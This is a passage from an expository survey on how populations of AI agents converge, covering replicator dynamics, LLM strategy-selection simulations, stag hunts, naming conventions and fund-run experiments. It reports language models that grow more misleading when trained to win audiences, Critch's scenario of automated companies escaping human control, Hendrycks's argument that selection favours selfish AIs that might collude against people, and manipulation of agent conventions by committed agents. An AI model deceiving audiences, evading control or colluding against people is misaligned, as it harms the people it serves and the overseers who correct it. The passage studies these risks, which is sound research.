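The theorem assumes that agents judge each action by what it earns in the current round. The two sellers earn 32 each when both charge 4, but they would earn 36 each if both charged 6. A price of 6 is dominated in a single round because a seller facing 6 can cut its own price to 4.5 and earn 40.5. If the sellers meet repeatedly, though, each may keep its price at 6 for fear that the other would retaliate against a cut. Repeated play can therefore support prices that elimination rules out.

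People can take a long time to find such an outcome. In an experiment reported in *From Imitation to Collusion* (Friedman, Huck and colleagues, 2013), people repeatedly chose how much to produce. They did not know the payoff rule but could see every rival's output and profit. Within 50 rounds they were competing fiercely. By round 100 their behaviour had begun to change, and output then fell below the Nash equilibrium, eventually reaching collusive levels. An observer who stopped at round 50 would have misjudged where the group was heading.

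For language models, the prompt can determine which incentives count, as the one-round and ten-round auctions showed. When Yao and colleagues left the number of rounds out of the prompt, their agents seemed to switch at random between short-term and long-term play, and the results became unstable. A difference between the agents could also make the one-round prediction more accurate. Two producers held back and tried to match each other when their payoffs from output differed only slightly, but essentially played best responses when the difference was large.

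Agents also have to respond to their payoffs. If seller B always charges 5, A's best response is 4.25, and the pair stays there however well A learns. Teo's experiments with Qwen 2.5, a family of openly available models from Alibaba, suggest that some language models are this rigid. Groups of four agents received 20 tokens per round for ten rounds and could put any number into a shared pot. Each token in the pot paid 0.4 to every member, so its contributor lost 0.6. In a single round, an agent therefore always earns the most by contributing nothing. People typically start by contributing about half and gradually cut back, while Qwen models of every size tested kept their contributions level or raised them.

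Concern for future rounds cannot fully explain this, because the models did not cut back even when the prompt identified the last round. Teo concludes that they recall a level of reasoning that suits the type of game and stick to it, rather than revising their beliefs as they play. If so, they are not adaptive in Milgrom and Roberts's sense. The largest of these models has 32 billion parameters, and newer models can behave differently. Gemini 3 Pro, for example, stopped cooperating in the last round.

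Finally, agents need to understand their payoffs correctly or have a way to correct their mistakes. Suppose seller A believes that raising its price by 1 loses it 1.5 sales, when it actually loses 2. A then calculates its best response as 4 + q/3. If B has the right figure, A's price settles at about 5.45 and B's at about 4.36, so A's mistake raises B's price too. A would expect to sell about 8.2 units but would sell only about 5.5, which gives it a chance to discover the error.

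Agents may not need to know the rule in advance. According to Milgrom and Roberts, the result can still hold for agents that know nothing about their rivals' payoffs, or even how many rivals they have, if they try different strategies and choose whichever does best on average. The prediction then applies except when they are experimenting. But an agent that never tests its beliefs against its results can keep charging the wrong price indefinitely.

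## When competition and copying remove the agents that differ

A group of agents can become more alike even if none of them learns anything. Companies may switch off agents that lose money, retrain them, or replace them with copies of a rival that earns more. Each agent may keep the same strategy for as long as it runs while the mix of strategies in the group changes.

### Selection without learning

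The standard model of this process is the replicator equation. Suppose a share xᵢ of a large population uses strategy i, which earns fᵢ, and the average payoff in the population is f̄. Then

dxᵢ/dt = xᵢ(fᵢ − f̄)

A strategy's share grows at a rate equal to its payoff minus the average payoff. If a strategy earns less than the average, its share shrinks, no matter how sensible the agents using it are.

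Suppose agents meet at random in groups of four, and each has one token. Contributors put their token into a pot, which doubles in value and is then split equally among all four. Free riders keep their token and still take their share of the pot. A contributor gets back only 0.5 of its token, so it earns 0.5 less than it would by free riding. If a share x of the population contributes, contributors earn 0.5 + 1.5x on average, free riders earn 1 + 1.5x, and the population averages 1 + x.

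If 90% contribute at the start, contributors earn 1.85 and the average is 1.90. After one period their share is 0.9 × (1 + 1.85 − 1.90), or 85.5%. Repeating the step gives:

| Period | Contributors | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| **0** | 90.0% | 1.90 |
| **2** | 79.3% | 1.79 |
| **4** | 60.8% | 1.61 |
| **6** | 36.4% | 1.36 |
| **8** | 15.5% | 1.16 |
| **10** | 4.9% | 1.05 |

Free riders earn more than contributors in every period, but the average payoff falls by almost half as free riding spreads. Selection depends only on agents' relative payoffs, so it can spread a strategy that lowers everyone's payoff.

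Competition and copying don't always make agents alike. In the two-server game, agents paired at random earn more on whichever server fewer of them use, so the population moves towards an even split between the two.

### Order without rational agents

Economists used a selection argument long before AI agents existed. In *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, Alchian (1950) argued that managers can't follow the instruction "maximise profit" because each action has a range of possible profits and these ranges overlap, so no one can know in advance which action will earn the most. In Alchian's account, the market selects among firms. Those that make a profit survive and those that make losses disappear, whether their results came from reasoning or luck.

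In his example, thousands of travellers leave Chicago on roads chosen at random, and only one road has petrol stations. Soon the only cars still moving are on that road. An observer might credit their drivers with foresight. If the petrol supplies move to another road, some of the stranded cars can start again and a new traffic pattern appears, although no driver has changed route.

Alchian also imagined a survey in which every employer denies adjusting the workforce when wages rise. After the rise, the firms that happen to use less labour have lower costs, so more of them survive, and the industry's average use of labour falls anyway. The same could happen with AI agents. A tester who examined them one at a time might find that none responds to a change in payoffs, and miss the population's response.

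Becker (1962), in *Irrational Behavior and Economic Theory*, went further by not relying on selection. Langlois (2009), in *Irrational Behavior and Rational Addiction*, explains that when a price changes, consumers can no longer afford some combinations of goods that they could afford before. Suppose consumers with 12 to spend buy a random quantity of bread, with every affordable quantity equally likely, and spend the rest on other things. At a price of 1 they can buy up to 12 loaves, and they average 6. At a price of 2 they can buy at most 6, and they average 3. Demand falls as the price rises, even though consumers choose at random. Becker applied the same reasoning to firms, which produce more on average at higher prices even if they choose randomly among the available output levels.

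According to Langlois, the economist Israel Kirzner objected that Becker had not eliminated rationality, because his consumers still take market prices as given. A bigger limitation for the question of convergence is that Becker's consumers, like Gode and Sunder's random traders, remain as varied as before, and only their combined behavior is orderly. Alchian's process does make the survivors alike, at least in the traits their survival depends on.

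### What selection needs

Selection has to be strong enough to outweigh chance. If contributing lowered an agent's payoff by 0.05 per period in the example above, rather than 0.5, the same decline would take about 100 periods instead of 10, and in a small population luck could easily reverse it. Alchian uses an example from the mathematician Émile Borel, in which two million Parisians pair off and toss coins once a second, eight hours a day, until the loser of the first toss draws level. After ten years, roughly a hundred pairs would still be playing. An agent that has made money for years may also have been lucky, and nobody can judge this without knowing how many others started out.

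The environment also has to change slowly. If the petrol moved to a new road every hour, no group of travellers would get far, and those still moving would be the ones who had been on the previous hour's road. Alchian points out that rapid change also undermines trial and error by individual firms, because a firm that does better after changing its behaviour can't tell whether the change was the reason. Rapid change is therefore a problem for the adaptive learners in the previous section too.

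Finally, selection can only spread strategies that some agent already uses. If every agent contributes at the start, the replicator equation keeps the share of contributors at 100% forever, even though a single free rider would earn more. Selection also reduces variety. By period 10, a population of 20 agents would have about one contributor left. If that one disappeared, selection could not bring contributing back, even if the rules later changed to favour it.

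In Alchian's account, new variety comes from innovation, some of it accidental, as when a firm copies a rival badly and the mistake turns out to be profitable. Exact copies of a language model provide less variety, and a market full of copies as rigid as those of Gemma 3 27B would have little to select from.

### Users who copy better-paid agents

Willis, Zhao and colleagues simulated selection among language-model agents in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026). They had Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini each describe strategies for a game in plain language and then turn the descriptions into code. Half of the prompts asked for a collective attitude, using words such as "altruistic" or "prosocial", and half for a selfish one, using words such as "opportunistic". Each model wrote 512 strategies per attitude for each of three games, for a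 total of 9,216 across the three models.

Every game lasts 20 rounds, and agents see only how many others cooperated in the previous round. The public goods game has the same payoffs as the token example above. In the collective risk game, everyone receives 2 if at least half the group contributes, and each agent that doesn't contribute keeps 1 either way. In the common pool game, agents draw on a stock that regrows, such as a forest, and each takes either half or all of its equal share. If every agent takes its full share in the same round, the stock is gone for good.

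The simulated population consists of 512 users, each with a model and an attitude. In each generation they play at least four games in groups of 4 or 64. Each user then looks at one random peer and copies that peer's model and attitude with probability

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(π′ − π)))

where π′ is the peer's payoff and π the user's own, both on a scale from 0 to 1. The number β determines how strongly payoffs affect copying. The main runs set it to 1, which makes selection fairly gentle: a user copies an equally successful peer half the time, and even the largest possible gap raises this only to 73%. Users can't see the peer's actual strategy, so after copying they draw a new one from those that the model wrote for that attitude. A small rate of random change keeps some variety in the population.

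The results below are for the populations after 2,000 generations, averaged over 100 runs. Welfare is the group's total payoff, scaled from the worst possible (0%) to the best possible (100%).

| Game | Group size | Collective users | Welfare | Most common pairing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Public goods** | 4 | 40% | 65% | Gemini, selfish (27%) |
| **Public goods** | 64 | 11% | 4% | GPT, selfish (65%) |
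| **Collective risk** | 4 | 18% | 57% | GPT, selfish (38%) |
| **Collective risk** | 64 | 9% | 23% | GPT, selfish (80%) |
| **Common pool** | 4 | 56% | 91% | Gemini, collective (43%) |
| **Common pool** | 64 | 19% | 15% | Claude, selfish (38%) |

In large groups, selfish users took over in all three games and welfare collapsed. The difference from small groups is partly due to the payoffs. In the public goods game the pot always doubles, so a contributor gets back 0.5 of its token in a group of four but only about 0.03 in a group of 64.

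Willis and colleagues suggest that chance also helps collective users survive in small groups, because it sometimes puts several of them together and those groups earn much more than others. Chance groupings didn't save the contributors in the token example, where the average payoffs already account for such groupings. The difference is probably that those contributors gave no matter what the others did, while many of the models' collective strategies cooperate only if enough others cooperated in the previous round.

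The model whose agents did best among themselves was not always the one whose strategies spread most. In the public goods game, groups made up entirely of Gemini's selfish strategies still achieved good welfare, largely because many of these strategies open by cooperating. Groups with a majority of GPT's selfish strategies came close to the worst possible result. Yet with 64 players, GPT's selfish strategies spread to 65% of users and Gemini's to only 16%. In the common pool game with 64 players, even groups made up entirely of Gemini's collective strategies reached only about 50% of the possible welfare.

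Making users more responsive to payoffs generally reduced the share of collective users further. With β at 4, where the largest payoff gap makes copying 98% likely, that share fell to between 3% and 6% in the large groups. In the four-player common pool game it fell from 56% to 12%, but welfare rose from 91% to 94% because 87% of users had switched to Gemini's selfish strategies, which manage the resource well in small groups. The number of "selfish" agents is therefore a poor measure of harm unless one also knows what a given model does when told to be selfish.

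The simulation also shows how two causes of similarity can combine. In the collective risk game with 64 players, 87% of users ended up with GPT under one attitude or the other. They copied it for its payoffs, but they would also acquire any built-in habits unrelated to payoffs. Selection can therefore turn one developer's quirks into a primary monoculture.

The results depend on users seeing what others earn and switching freely. Willis and colleagues leave out brand loyalty and switching costs, and they present their findings as signs of risk rather than forecasts.

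### Training models to win an audience

Competition can also change an agent through retraining. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to sell products, win votes or attract attention on social media. For each real product description, candidate biography or news article, a model wrote two messages. GPT-4o mini simulated twenty people with different personal profiles, who chose between the messages. The researchers then trained the model on the winning message and discarded the other. In a variant called text feedback, they also trained the model to predict what the audience thought of both messages.

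This is selection among messages rather than agents, but it works similarly because whatever wins appears more often in the next version. El and Zou then had the trained models compete against the untrained originals and used GPT-4o to check the messages for misleading content. Their abstract pairs some gains with harms from a different model or training method, so the figures here are all for text feedback and pair each gain with the harm from the same model. The gain is the trained model's win rate minus 50%.

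| Task and model | Gain in points | Misleading before | Misleading after |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Sales, Qwen** | +0.5 | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| **Sales, Llama** | +5.9 | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| **Elections, Qwen** | +3.0 | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| **Elections, Llama** | +4.9 | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| **Social media, Qwen** | +7.5 | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| **Social media, Llama** | +2.4 | 7.8% | 5.5% |

Misleading content rose in five of the six cases, even though the models had instructions to stay truthful. In one sales pitch, the trained model praised a watch case's "soft and flexible silicone material", although there was no mention of silicone in the product description. Populist rhetoric in the election messages and encouragement of unsafe behaviour on social media also increased for both models.

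Most of the increases are small in absolute terms. Qwen, for example, made about four more misleading sales pitches per thousand. It is also unclear whether the misleading claims won the audience over. With the simpler training method, the share of Qwen's pitches that were misleading rose from 0.9% to 1.4%, while its win rate hardly changed. Llama gained attention on social media while spreading less disinformation.

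Real people preferred the trained Llama's product descriptions in 520 of 925 comparisons (56%), which supports the gains. El and Zou did not test whether people would have punished the false claims if they had discovered them. Returns and bad reviews would give a seller a different payoff from one based only on getting the first click.

### Processes that outlast their agents

Under selection, changing a few agents may achieve little. *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (Critch, 2021) calls a process robust if it continues after a disturbance, and agent-agnostic if it doesn't depend on which agents carry out which steps. Critch's example is a group of people walking to a restaurant. If one of them stops, the others carry on and the straggler catches up. Different people may lead at different times, but the group still arrives. Someone who wants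 to keep one person away from the restaurant may find it easier to persuade the whole group to eat elsewhere.

Critch's main example is a fictional "production web". Companies adopt software that automates management, and those that hold back lose business to those that don't. The automated companies increasingly trade with one another, until people can no longer control them and the companies use up resources that people need to survive. Critch tells several versions of the story, which differ in whether software replaces managers or engineers first, and in whether banks automate or lose the companies' business because they are too slow. The ending is the same because competition rewards faster production in every version.

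In the token example, suppose that someone converts half of the free riders into contributors in period 10. The share of contributors jumps from 4.9% to about 52%, but because the payoffs haven't changed, it falls back to near 5% after another five or six periods. Critch recommends working on both the agents and the competitive pressure, and regards the two as complementary.

Critch's stories illustrate what such a process would look like, but they don't show how likely it is. A reader who reviewed the post objects that Critch assumes companies always make the most efficient change, when large firms can stay inefficient for a long time and customers may rebel. In effect, this reader doubts that selection is strong enough. Another reader thinks the greatest dangers do come from what particular AI agents want, and that the post distracts from them.

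Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argues more generally that natural selection operates wherever individuals vary, later versions resemble earlier ones, and some variants spread faster than others. AI agents meet these conditions because developers build different systems, reuse designs and data, and drop what doesn't sell. Hendrycks expects selection to favour "selfish" agents, by which he means agents whose behaviour spreads their own kind at others' expense, whether or not they intend it. An agent told never to break the law has fewer options than one told not to get caught, so the second agent will do better whenever breaking the law is profitable.

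The conditions show that some selection will happen, but not which traits it will favour. Hendrycks himself lists usefulness and accuracy among the traits that help an agent spread. The option to break the law is worth having only if the gains exceed the expected penalties, which depend on how well people can detect violations and how they respond.

One objection is that well-aligned agents could coordinate to resist the pressure. Hendrycks accepts that coordination could stop selection, and proposes a "Leviathan", an alliance of AI agents and people that restrains agents that exploit others. In the token example, fining each free rider more than 0.5 would make contributors spread instead. But Hendrycks warns that the alliance would fail against an agent stronger than all the others combined, and that its members might collude against people. Whether agents would coordinate also depends on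 whom they are aligned with. The selfish agents in Willis and colleagues' simulation were doing what their users had asked, and agents like these would restrain themselves only if their users wanted it or their developers insisted. The simulation can't show whether coordination would work, because its agents couldn't communicate.

Another objection is that selection may be weak where a few developers decide which models exist. Alchian's argument partly supports this, since a firm only needs to make a profit and do better than its actual rivals to survive. With few rivals, a developer may survive with a cautious model that earns less than it could. Hendrycks replies that developers' choices are largely a response to competition, and that anyone who thinks selection is weak has to show that AI agents will adapt slowly, vary little and face little competition.

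Even with few developers, agents can vary enough for selection to act on them. Users in Willis and colleagues' population had only three models to choose from, but selfish agents still took over in large groups because users could also choose the instructions. Developers can influence how a model interprets those instructions. In groups of four, Gemini's selfish strategies spread to most users of the common pool without ruining it, but in groups of 64, none of the three models prevented its collapse.

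## Which outcome agents reach when several are stable

Learning and selection both move agents towards whatever currently earns more, which can depend on what most other agents are already doing. Payoffs that reward matching give agents a reason to make the same choice but don't determine which one, so agents under the same rules may all settle on one choice in one market and a different one in another.

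### A safe choice and a better one

Suppose AI agents from many companies meet in pairs. Each agent either joins a project with its partner or works alone. The project pays 4 to each if both join, but an agent that joins without its partner gets nothing. Working alone always pays 3. This is a stag hunt like the one with deer and hares, except that the safe choice is worth more:

| | Join | Work alone |
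|---|---|---|
| **Join** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **Work alone** | 3, 0 | 3, 3 |

There are two equilibria: both agents join, or both work alone. If a share x of the population joins, an agent that joins earns 4x on average, which is more than the 3 it would earn by working alone only if x is above 75%.

Suppose that in every round a random tenth of the agents reconsider, and choose whatever earned more on average in the round before. If 70% join at the start, joining earns 2.8 and working alone earns 3, so the agents that reconsider all work alone. The share of joiners falls to 63%, then to 57%, and after ten rounds to 24%. If 80% join at the start, joining earns 3.2, and the share rises to 93% after ten rounds. The first population ends up earning 3 per agent and the second 4, although the rules are the same and most agents in both began by joining.

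Both outcomes are stable, because the population returns to either one after a small disturbance. The starting points that lead to an outcome are its basin of attraction. Working alone has the larger basin, which covers every starting point below 75% joiners. A population with exactly 75% joiners is also in equilibrium, since both choices earn 3, but if a single agent switches, the population moves toward one of the two stable outcomes.

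Economists call an equilibrium payoff-dominant if every agent earns more in it than in any other equilibrium, which is true of joining. In a symmetric game with two choices, an equilibrium is risk-dominant if its choice is the best response to a partner that is equally likely to do either. Against such a partner, joining earns 2 on average and working alone earns 3, so working alone is risk-dominant. If working alone paid only 1.5, joining would be worthwhile with more than 37.5% joiners, and it would be both payoff-dominant and risk-dominant.

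### Counting the mistakes

*Learning, Mutation, and Long Run Equilibria in Games* (Kandori, Mailath and Rob, 1993) and *The Evolution of Conventions* (Young, 1993) model agents who mostly play a best response to what others have done recently but occasionally choose at random. A few random choices make no lasting difference, but if enough of them happen together, the agents' best responses then lead the population to a different stable outcome.

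Suppose ten agents each respond to the previous round's choices, with a 10% chance of doing the opposite of the best response. Joining is the best response only when more than 75% of agents join. If everyone is joining, three mistakes in the same round reduce the share of joiners to 70%, and working alone is the best response from then on. At least three mistakes happen in about 7% of rounds, so joining lasts for 14 rounds on average. Switching from everyone working alone to joining takes at least eight mistakes in the same round, which happens about once in 2.7 million rounds.

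When mistakes are rarer, both changes take longer, and the gap between them widens. With a 1% chance of a mistake, the group stops joining after about 8,800 rounds on average, and would need more than 200 trillion rounds to start again. As the chance of a mistake approaches zero, the share of time the group spends working alone approaches 100%. Both papers found that rare mistakes favour the risk-dominant outcome this way in two-choice coordination games, even if every agent would earn more in the other outcome.

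How much this matters in practice depends on how many rounds the agents play. If each of 100 agents has a 10% chance of making a mistake in a round, 26 must make one in the same round before the group stops joining, which happens about once in 240,000 rounds. A group that size could easily stay at its starting outcome for an entire run.

The result also assumes that agents are equally prone to mistakes in both outcomes. If the ten agents erred 0.1% of the time when everyone was joining and 40% of the time when everyone was working alone, joining would last about eight million rounds and working alone about 80. Counting mistakes therefore gives the right answer only if one knows how often agents make them in each situation, which for language models has to be measured by experiment.

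### How language models settle on a name

In the stag hunt, the two stable outcomes have different payoffs. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, studied a game in which all the stable outcomes have the same payoff. Two agents, drawn at random from a group, each pick a letter from a list. If the letters match, both gain 100 points, and otherwise both lose 50. Each agent remembers its last five encounters. It is prompted to maximise its own points and is not told that it belongs to a group.

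With two letters, Q and M, an agent whose partner says Q with probability p earns 150p − 50 on average by saying Q and 100 − 150p by saying M. Q is better if p is above 1/2 and M if it is below, so neither letter is payoff-dominant or risk-dominant. There is also no obvious choice, as the number 1 was for models in Ballestero and colleagues' experiment, unless the list includes the letter A. When the researchers offered the whole alphabet, groups always settled on A, which most agents chose from the start.

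Groups of 24 agents choosing from a list of ten letters settled on a shared letter with all four models tested: three versions of Meta's Llama and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Groups of 200 also did. Some letters won much more often than others, whereas each would have been equally likely to win if the agents had been neutral. The letters that won most often differed from model to model.

A single agent may show no sign of this bias. Llama 3.1 picked M in 50.8% of its first choices between Q and M, which is not significantly different from half. In its second encounter, it nearly always repeated a letter that had matched and switched from one that had not, and it still showed no significant preference. By the third encounter, it chose M 56.3% of the time. After failing to match with M and then with Q, an agent went back to M 84.8% of the time, but after failing with Q and then with M, it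 went back to Q only 45.1% of the time. Once M had a small lead, agents matched on it more often, and the lead grew.

A test that asks one agent one question at a time, like the picking version of Ballestero and colleagues' experiment, would miss a preference of this kind. The agents' common origin still affects the outcome, but through how they react to past successes and failures.

### Larger groups are more predictable

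In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026) kept the same payoffs and varied group size. The agents chose between two words, and the researchers picked pairs with a social meaning to look for bias. They measured how likely each of four models was to choose each word after every possible history, then used those probabilities to simulate groups far larger than they could have run directly.

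When agents based on OpenAI's GPT-4o chose between "White" and "African", the groups that reached agreement settled on "African" this often:

| Agents in the group | Share of runs |
|---|---|
| **3** | 60% |
| **10** | 72% |
| **100** | 98% |
| **1,000** | 100% |

In a small group, a few lucky matches early on can make either word the convention. In a large group, the luck averages out, and because all the agents begin with empty memories, every run follows nearly the same path. A larger group therefore makes an existing convention harder to displace by accident, as in the stag hunt, and makes a new one easier to predict for someone who knows how the model responds.

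A single agent's preference is not enough to predict which outcome a group will reach. Single Llama agents preferred "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more tended to settle on "gay". When the choice was between "her" and "his", single agents of all four models had similar preferences, but groups of Qwen and Microsoft's Phi settled on "her", while groups of GPT and Llama settled on "his".

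Large groups of Llama agents choosing between "less" and "more" never settled on either word. Flint and colleagues found that neither consensus was stable, because even if everyone used the same word, agents would depart from it often enough to break up the agreement. Agreement on either word is a Nash equilibrium, since an agent that departs from it can only lose points, but these agents didn't respond to the payoffs consistently enough to maintain it.

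Every group in both studies consisted of copies of one model. Different models favour different words, so a mixed group might take longer to agree, or it might settle on the word favoured by the model least likely to switch.

### Overturning a convention

Ashery and colleagues also tested how many agents it takes to replace an established letter. After a group had agreed on Q or M, they added agents that always said the other letter.

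These committed agents can succeed without being a majority because ordinary agents remember only a handful of partners. If ordinary agents responded to the choices of the whole group, the committed agents would have to make up more than half of it. Suppose every ordinary agent uses the letter that most of its last five partners used. If 20% of the group is committed, about 6% of the ordinary agents will have met at least three committed agents in their last five encounters. Those agents switch, which makes the new letter more common and leads others to switch. In a large group, all the ordinary agents end up switching if the committed share is above about 17%. Below that, only a few use the new letter at any one time.

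Compared with this benchmark, the language models varied widely. The smallest committed share that overturned a convention was 2% (one agent in a group of 48), for Llama 3, and the largest was 67%, a majority, for Llama 2. Ashery and colleagues cite an experiment with people in which the threshold was about 25%. Overturning the letter that a model's groups tended to favour took more committed agents than overturning the other one.

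Groups of Llama 3.1 agents abandoned the less favoured letter even without any committed agents. The agents strayed from one letter more readily than from the other, so the counting argument's assumption that mistakes are equally likely from either letter does not hold here. The payoffs cannot explain this difference, because they are the same for both letters.

This makes conventions among AI agents a possible target for manipulation. Someone who controls a small share of the agents on a platform could change what all of them do, and would need fewer agents if the model has only a weak tendency to keep the existing convention. But the experiments used meaningless letters and unusually simple encounters, and the share needed ranged from 2% to 67%, so it is hard to say what share would be enough elsewhere.

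### Following the majority for no reward

Ashery and colleagues always rewarded agents for matching, so their experiment cannot show how much of the agreement the reward caused. *AI agents can coordinate via majority-following beyond human scale* (De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia, *Science Advances*, 2026) suggests that some agreement would have appeared without it. In that study, agents chose between two meaningless opinions and had nothing to gain from either. According to an earlier version, *AI Agents Can Coordinate Beyond Human Scale* (2024), half the group started with each opinion. One agent at a time saw a list of what all the others supported, and the prompt asked which opinion it wanted to support. The agents had no memory, no score and no instruction to agree.

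Nearly all of the ten models tended to side with the majority. Let m be the lead of the first opinion, meaning its share of the group minus the share of the second. The probability that an agent chooses the first opinion was close to

P(m) = ½ [tanh(βm) + 1]

The function tanh rises smoothly from −1 to 1, and physicists also use this formula to model how atoms in a magnet line up with one another. De Marzo and colleagues call β the majority force, and it measures how strongly an agent follows the others. Suppose 60% of the group supports the first opinion, so that m is 0.2. An agent then chooses that opinion 60% of the time if β is 1, which preserves the split, and 77% of the time if β is 3, which makes the majority grow.

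Complete agreement requires a stronger force in larger groups. When everyone agrees, an agent still picks the other opinion with a probability of about e^(−2β). In a group of N agents, the expected number of such strays is N times that, and it is below one only if β is greater than half the natural logarithm of N. That is about 2.0 for 50 agents and 3.5 for 1,000. For most models, β also fell as the group grew, so each had a size beyond which agreement became extremely unlikely:

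| Model | Largest group likely to agree |
|---|---|
| **Llama 3 70B** | about 30 |
| **GPT-4o** | about 80 |
| **GPT-4 Turbo** | about 1,000 |
| **Claude 3.5 Sonnet** | more than 1,000 (no limit found) |

All of these models are from 2024 or earlier. More capable models generally had higher limits, so newer ones may well exceed them.

The agents converged by copying each other, not by following payoffs, because an agent earned the same whichever opinion it chose. They shared a tendency to follow the majority, which they presumably acquired in training. The researchers kept swapping the opinions' labels at random, so a shared preference for one label could not build up support for one side. The standard prompt called the other agents "friends", which might have encouraged conformity, but the more capable models behaved much the same when the prompt said "people" instead.

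Copying the majority and responding to payoffs can lead to opposite results. In the stag hunt with 70% joiners, an agent that responds to payoffs works alone, while one that copies the majority joins, so only a population of copiers would reach the better outcome. With 30% joiners, both kinds would end up working alone. To test which kind of agent a model is, an experimenter could start with between 50% and 75% joiners, where the two predictions differ.

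Copiers follow the majority even when it is wrong, because their behaviour doesn't depend on what the choice earns. *Artificial intelligence agents spontaneously conform to the majority opinion* (Dolan, 2026) reports that two follow-up studies suggest models can adopt incorrect answers and unsafe values in the same way.

The limits on group size don't apply to the naming game, where 200 agents could agree and larger groups became more predictable. Flint and colleagues point out that their agents see only their own encounters, while agents that follow the majority see the whole group. The two designs also differ in memory and reward, so comparing them doesn't show which difference matters most.

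### Investors in a fund run

Payoffs like those of the stag hunt also occur in finance, where the safe choice can be to withdraw one's money before others do. In *Ex Machina*, a 2025 paper for a Bank for International Settlements conference, Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues had AI agents make this decision. In 2026, Anand and colleagues published a revised version, which used a different language model, as a European Central Bank working paper.

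A fund has 50 investors, of whom 30 decide whether to withdraw or stay. Withdrawing pays 1. To pay it, the fund has to sell assets worth 1.25, and the loss falls on those who stay. If W investors withdraw, each of those who stay earns

2θ × (50 − 1.25W) / (50 − W)

where θ, between 0 and 1, is the strength of the fund's investments. At a strength of 0.6, staying pays 1.2 if nobody withdraws and about 0.79 if the other 29 all do. It is the better choice if fewer than 20 others withdraw.

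Withdrawing is better below a strength of 0.5, and staying is better above about 0.76, whatever the other investors do. Between those levels, a full run and no run are both equilibria, and everyone earns more without the run. The risk-dominant choice switches from withdrawing to staying at about 0.558: an investor that expects each of the others to withdraw with probability one half does better to withdraw below that level and stay above it.

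The first kind of agent was a Q-learner, a simple program that learns by trial and error. It keeps an estimate of what each choice earns at each level of strength. After every round, it adjusts the estimate for the choice it made, moving it a tenth of the way towards what it earned. Each program trained for 500,000 rounds, choosing mostly at random at first and gradually less so.

The Q-learners always ended up acting together, and they switched from withdrawing to staying at 0.558, the risk-dominant level. A likely reason is that they start by acting at random. In the early rounds, about half of the other learners withdraw at any strength, as the definition of risk dominance assumes. The learners adapt to that mixture, and by the time the randomness fades, they are all in the same basin of attraction. Rare mistakes over a very long period would favour the same outcome, but the random start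 is enough to produce it here.

The second kind of agent was a language model that read a description of the game and decided once, without practice. The 2025 version used two small OpenAI models. One, o3-mini, switched fairly sharply at or slightly below the risk-dominant level when selling assets was cheap, but less cleanly when it was expensive. The 2026 version used DeepSeek's R1, whose agents all withdrew from very weak funds and all stayed in very strong ones, but between 0.5 and 0.76 some withdrew and others stayed.

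The agents were copies of one model with identical instructions and the randomness of its output set to the minimum. Anand and colleagues used a second model to analyse the agents' written reasoning. The agents accurately calculated how many withdrawals would make staying a mistake. At a strength of 0.55, their answers averaged 13.6, close to the correct 13.3. But they disagreed about what the others would do. Agents that expected everyone to choose the best common outcome stayed. Those that assumed the others were equally likely to stay or withdraw, or that guarded against the worst case, withdrew. The payoffs make either belief reasonable if enough others share it, and the prompt gave the agents no reason to settle on one.

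The agents did better with less precise information. When each agent received only its own reading of the fund's strength, with an error of up to 0.05 in either direction, all of them reasoned that the others would withdraw below some threshold reading. In theory, this case has a single equilibrium with a threshold of about 0.57, and the agents' withdrawals followed it closely. Some agents recognised the situation as a standard model from economics, so their success may come partly from textbooks in the training data.

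The two kinds of agent differed most when the fund could fail. In this version, staying pays nothing with probability 1 − θ and otherwise pays twice what a fund of strength one half paid before, so the average payoff is unchanged. The language models compared average payoffs and behaved as they had without the risk. The Q-learners withdrew even from funds so strong that staying would have earned more on average whatever the others did.

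This happens because a Q-learner stops collecting evidence about a choice it has given up. Suppose a fund's strength is 0.8 and nobody withdraws, so staying is worth 1.6 on average. If a learner's estimate is at that level, five failures in a row reduce it to 0.94, below the guaranteed payoff of 1 from withdrawing. The chance of five straight failures is only about 1 in 3,000, but such a streak is likely to occur over thousands of rounds. The learner then withdraws and seldom tries staying again, so it rarely gets evidence that it was unlucky. Psychologists call this the hot stove effect, after a cat that sits on a hot stove and then avoids cold stoves too.

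| | Q-learners | DeepSeek R1 |
|---|---|---|
| **Strength known** | All switch at 0.558 | Split between 0.5 and 0.76 |
| **Strength known, fund may fail** | Withdraw even from strong funds | Much the same as without the risk |
| **Private, imprecise readings** | Withdraw too often when readings are poor | Close to the predicted threshold |

*Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence* (Anand and colleagues, 2026) describes the Q-learners' run as a "lose-lose" equilibrium. That description fits funds of middling strength, but for the strongest funds a run is not an equilibrium, because any single investor would gain on average by staying. In the paper's 2025 version, a Q-learner with no other investors in the fund withdrew too often when the fund could fail. Much of the similarity between the 30 learners therefore comes from a shared flaw that would exist even without any reward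 for acting alike.

The Q-learners also had half a million rounds of experience and the language models had none, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of design. In the 2025 version, some language models did see a short summary of the previous round. For GPT-4o mini, this made the change from withdrawing to staying more gradual, so a little experience did not make its agents act alike.

Neither version put both kinds of agent in the same fund, where one kind's behavior could change the other's best choice. For example, if half of the 30 investors were Q-learners and all of them withdrew from a fund with a strength of 0.6, a language-model investor would do better to stay only if fewer than five of the other 14 language-model investors withdrew.

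## When a common strategy is unstable

Agents can share an equilibrium strategy and still fail to stay with it. In the stag hunt, for example, the equilibrium in which 75% of agents join the hunt ends once a single agent switches. Whether agents stay with a shared strategy depends on the payoffs, how they learn, and whether they are copies of one another.

### Returning to an equilibrium and resisting invasion

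A Nash equilibrium guarantees only that no agent can gain by changing its strategy while the others keep theirs. It is locally stable if the agents return to it after any small enough disturbance, even one that moves several of them at once. Some definitions are weaker. *SA-IGA* (2018), which analyses a learning method meant to reach good outcomes for a whole group, requires only that agents that start close enough to the equilibrium stay close to it. Under both definitions, stability depends on the learning method, so the same equilibrium can be stable under one method and unstable under another.

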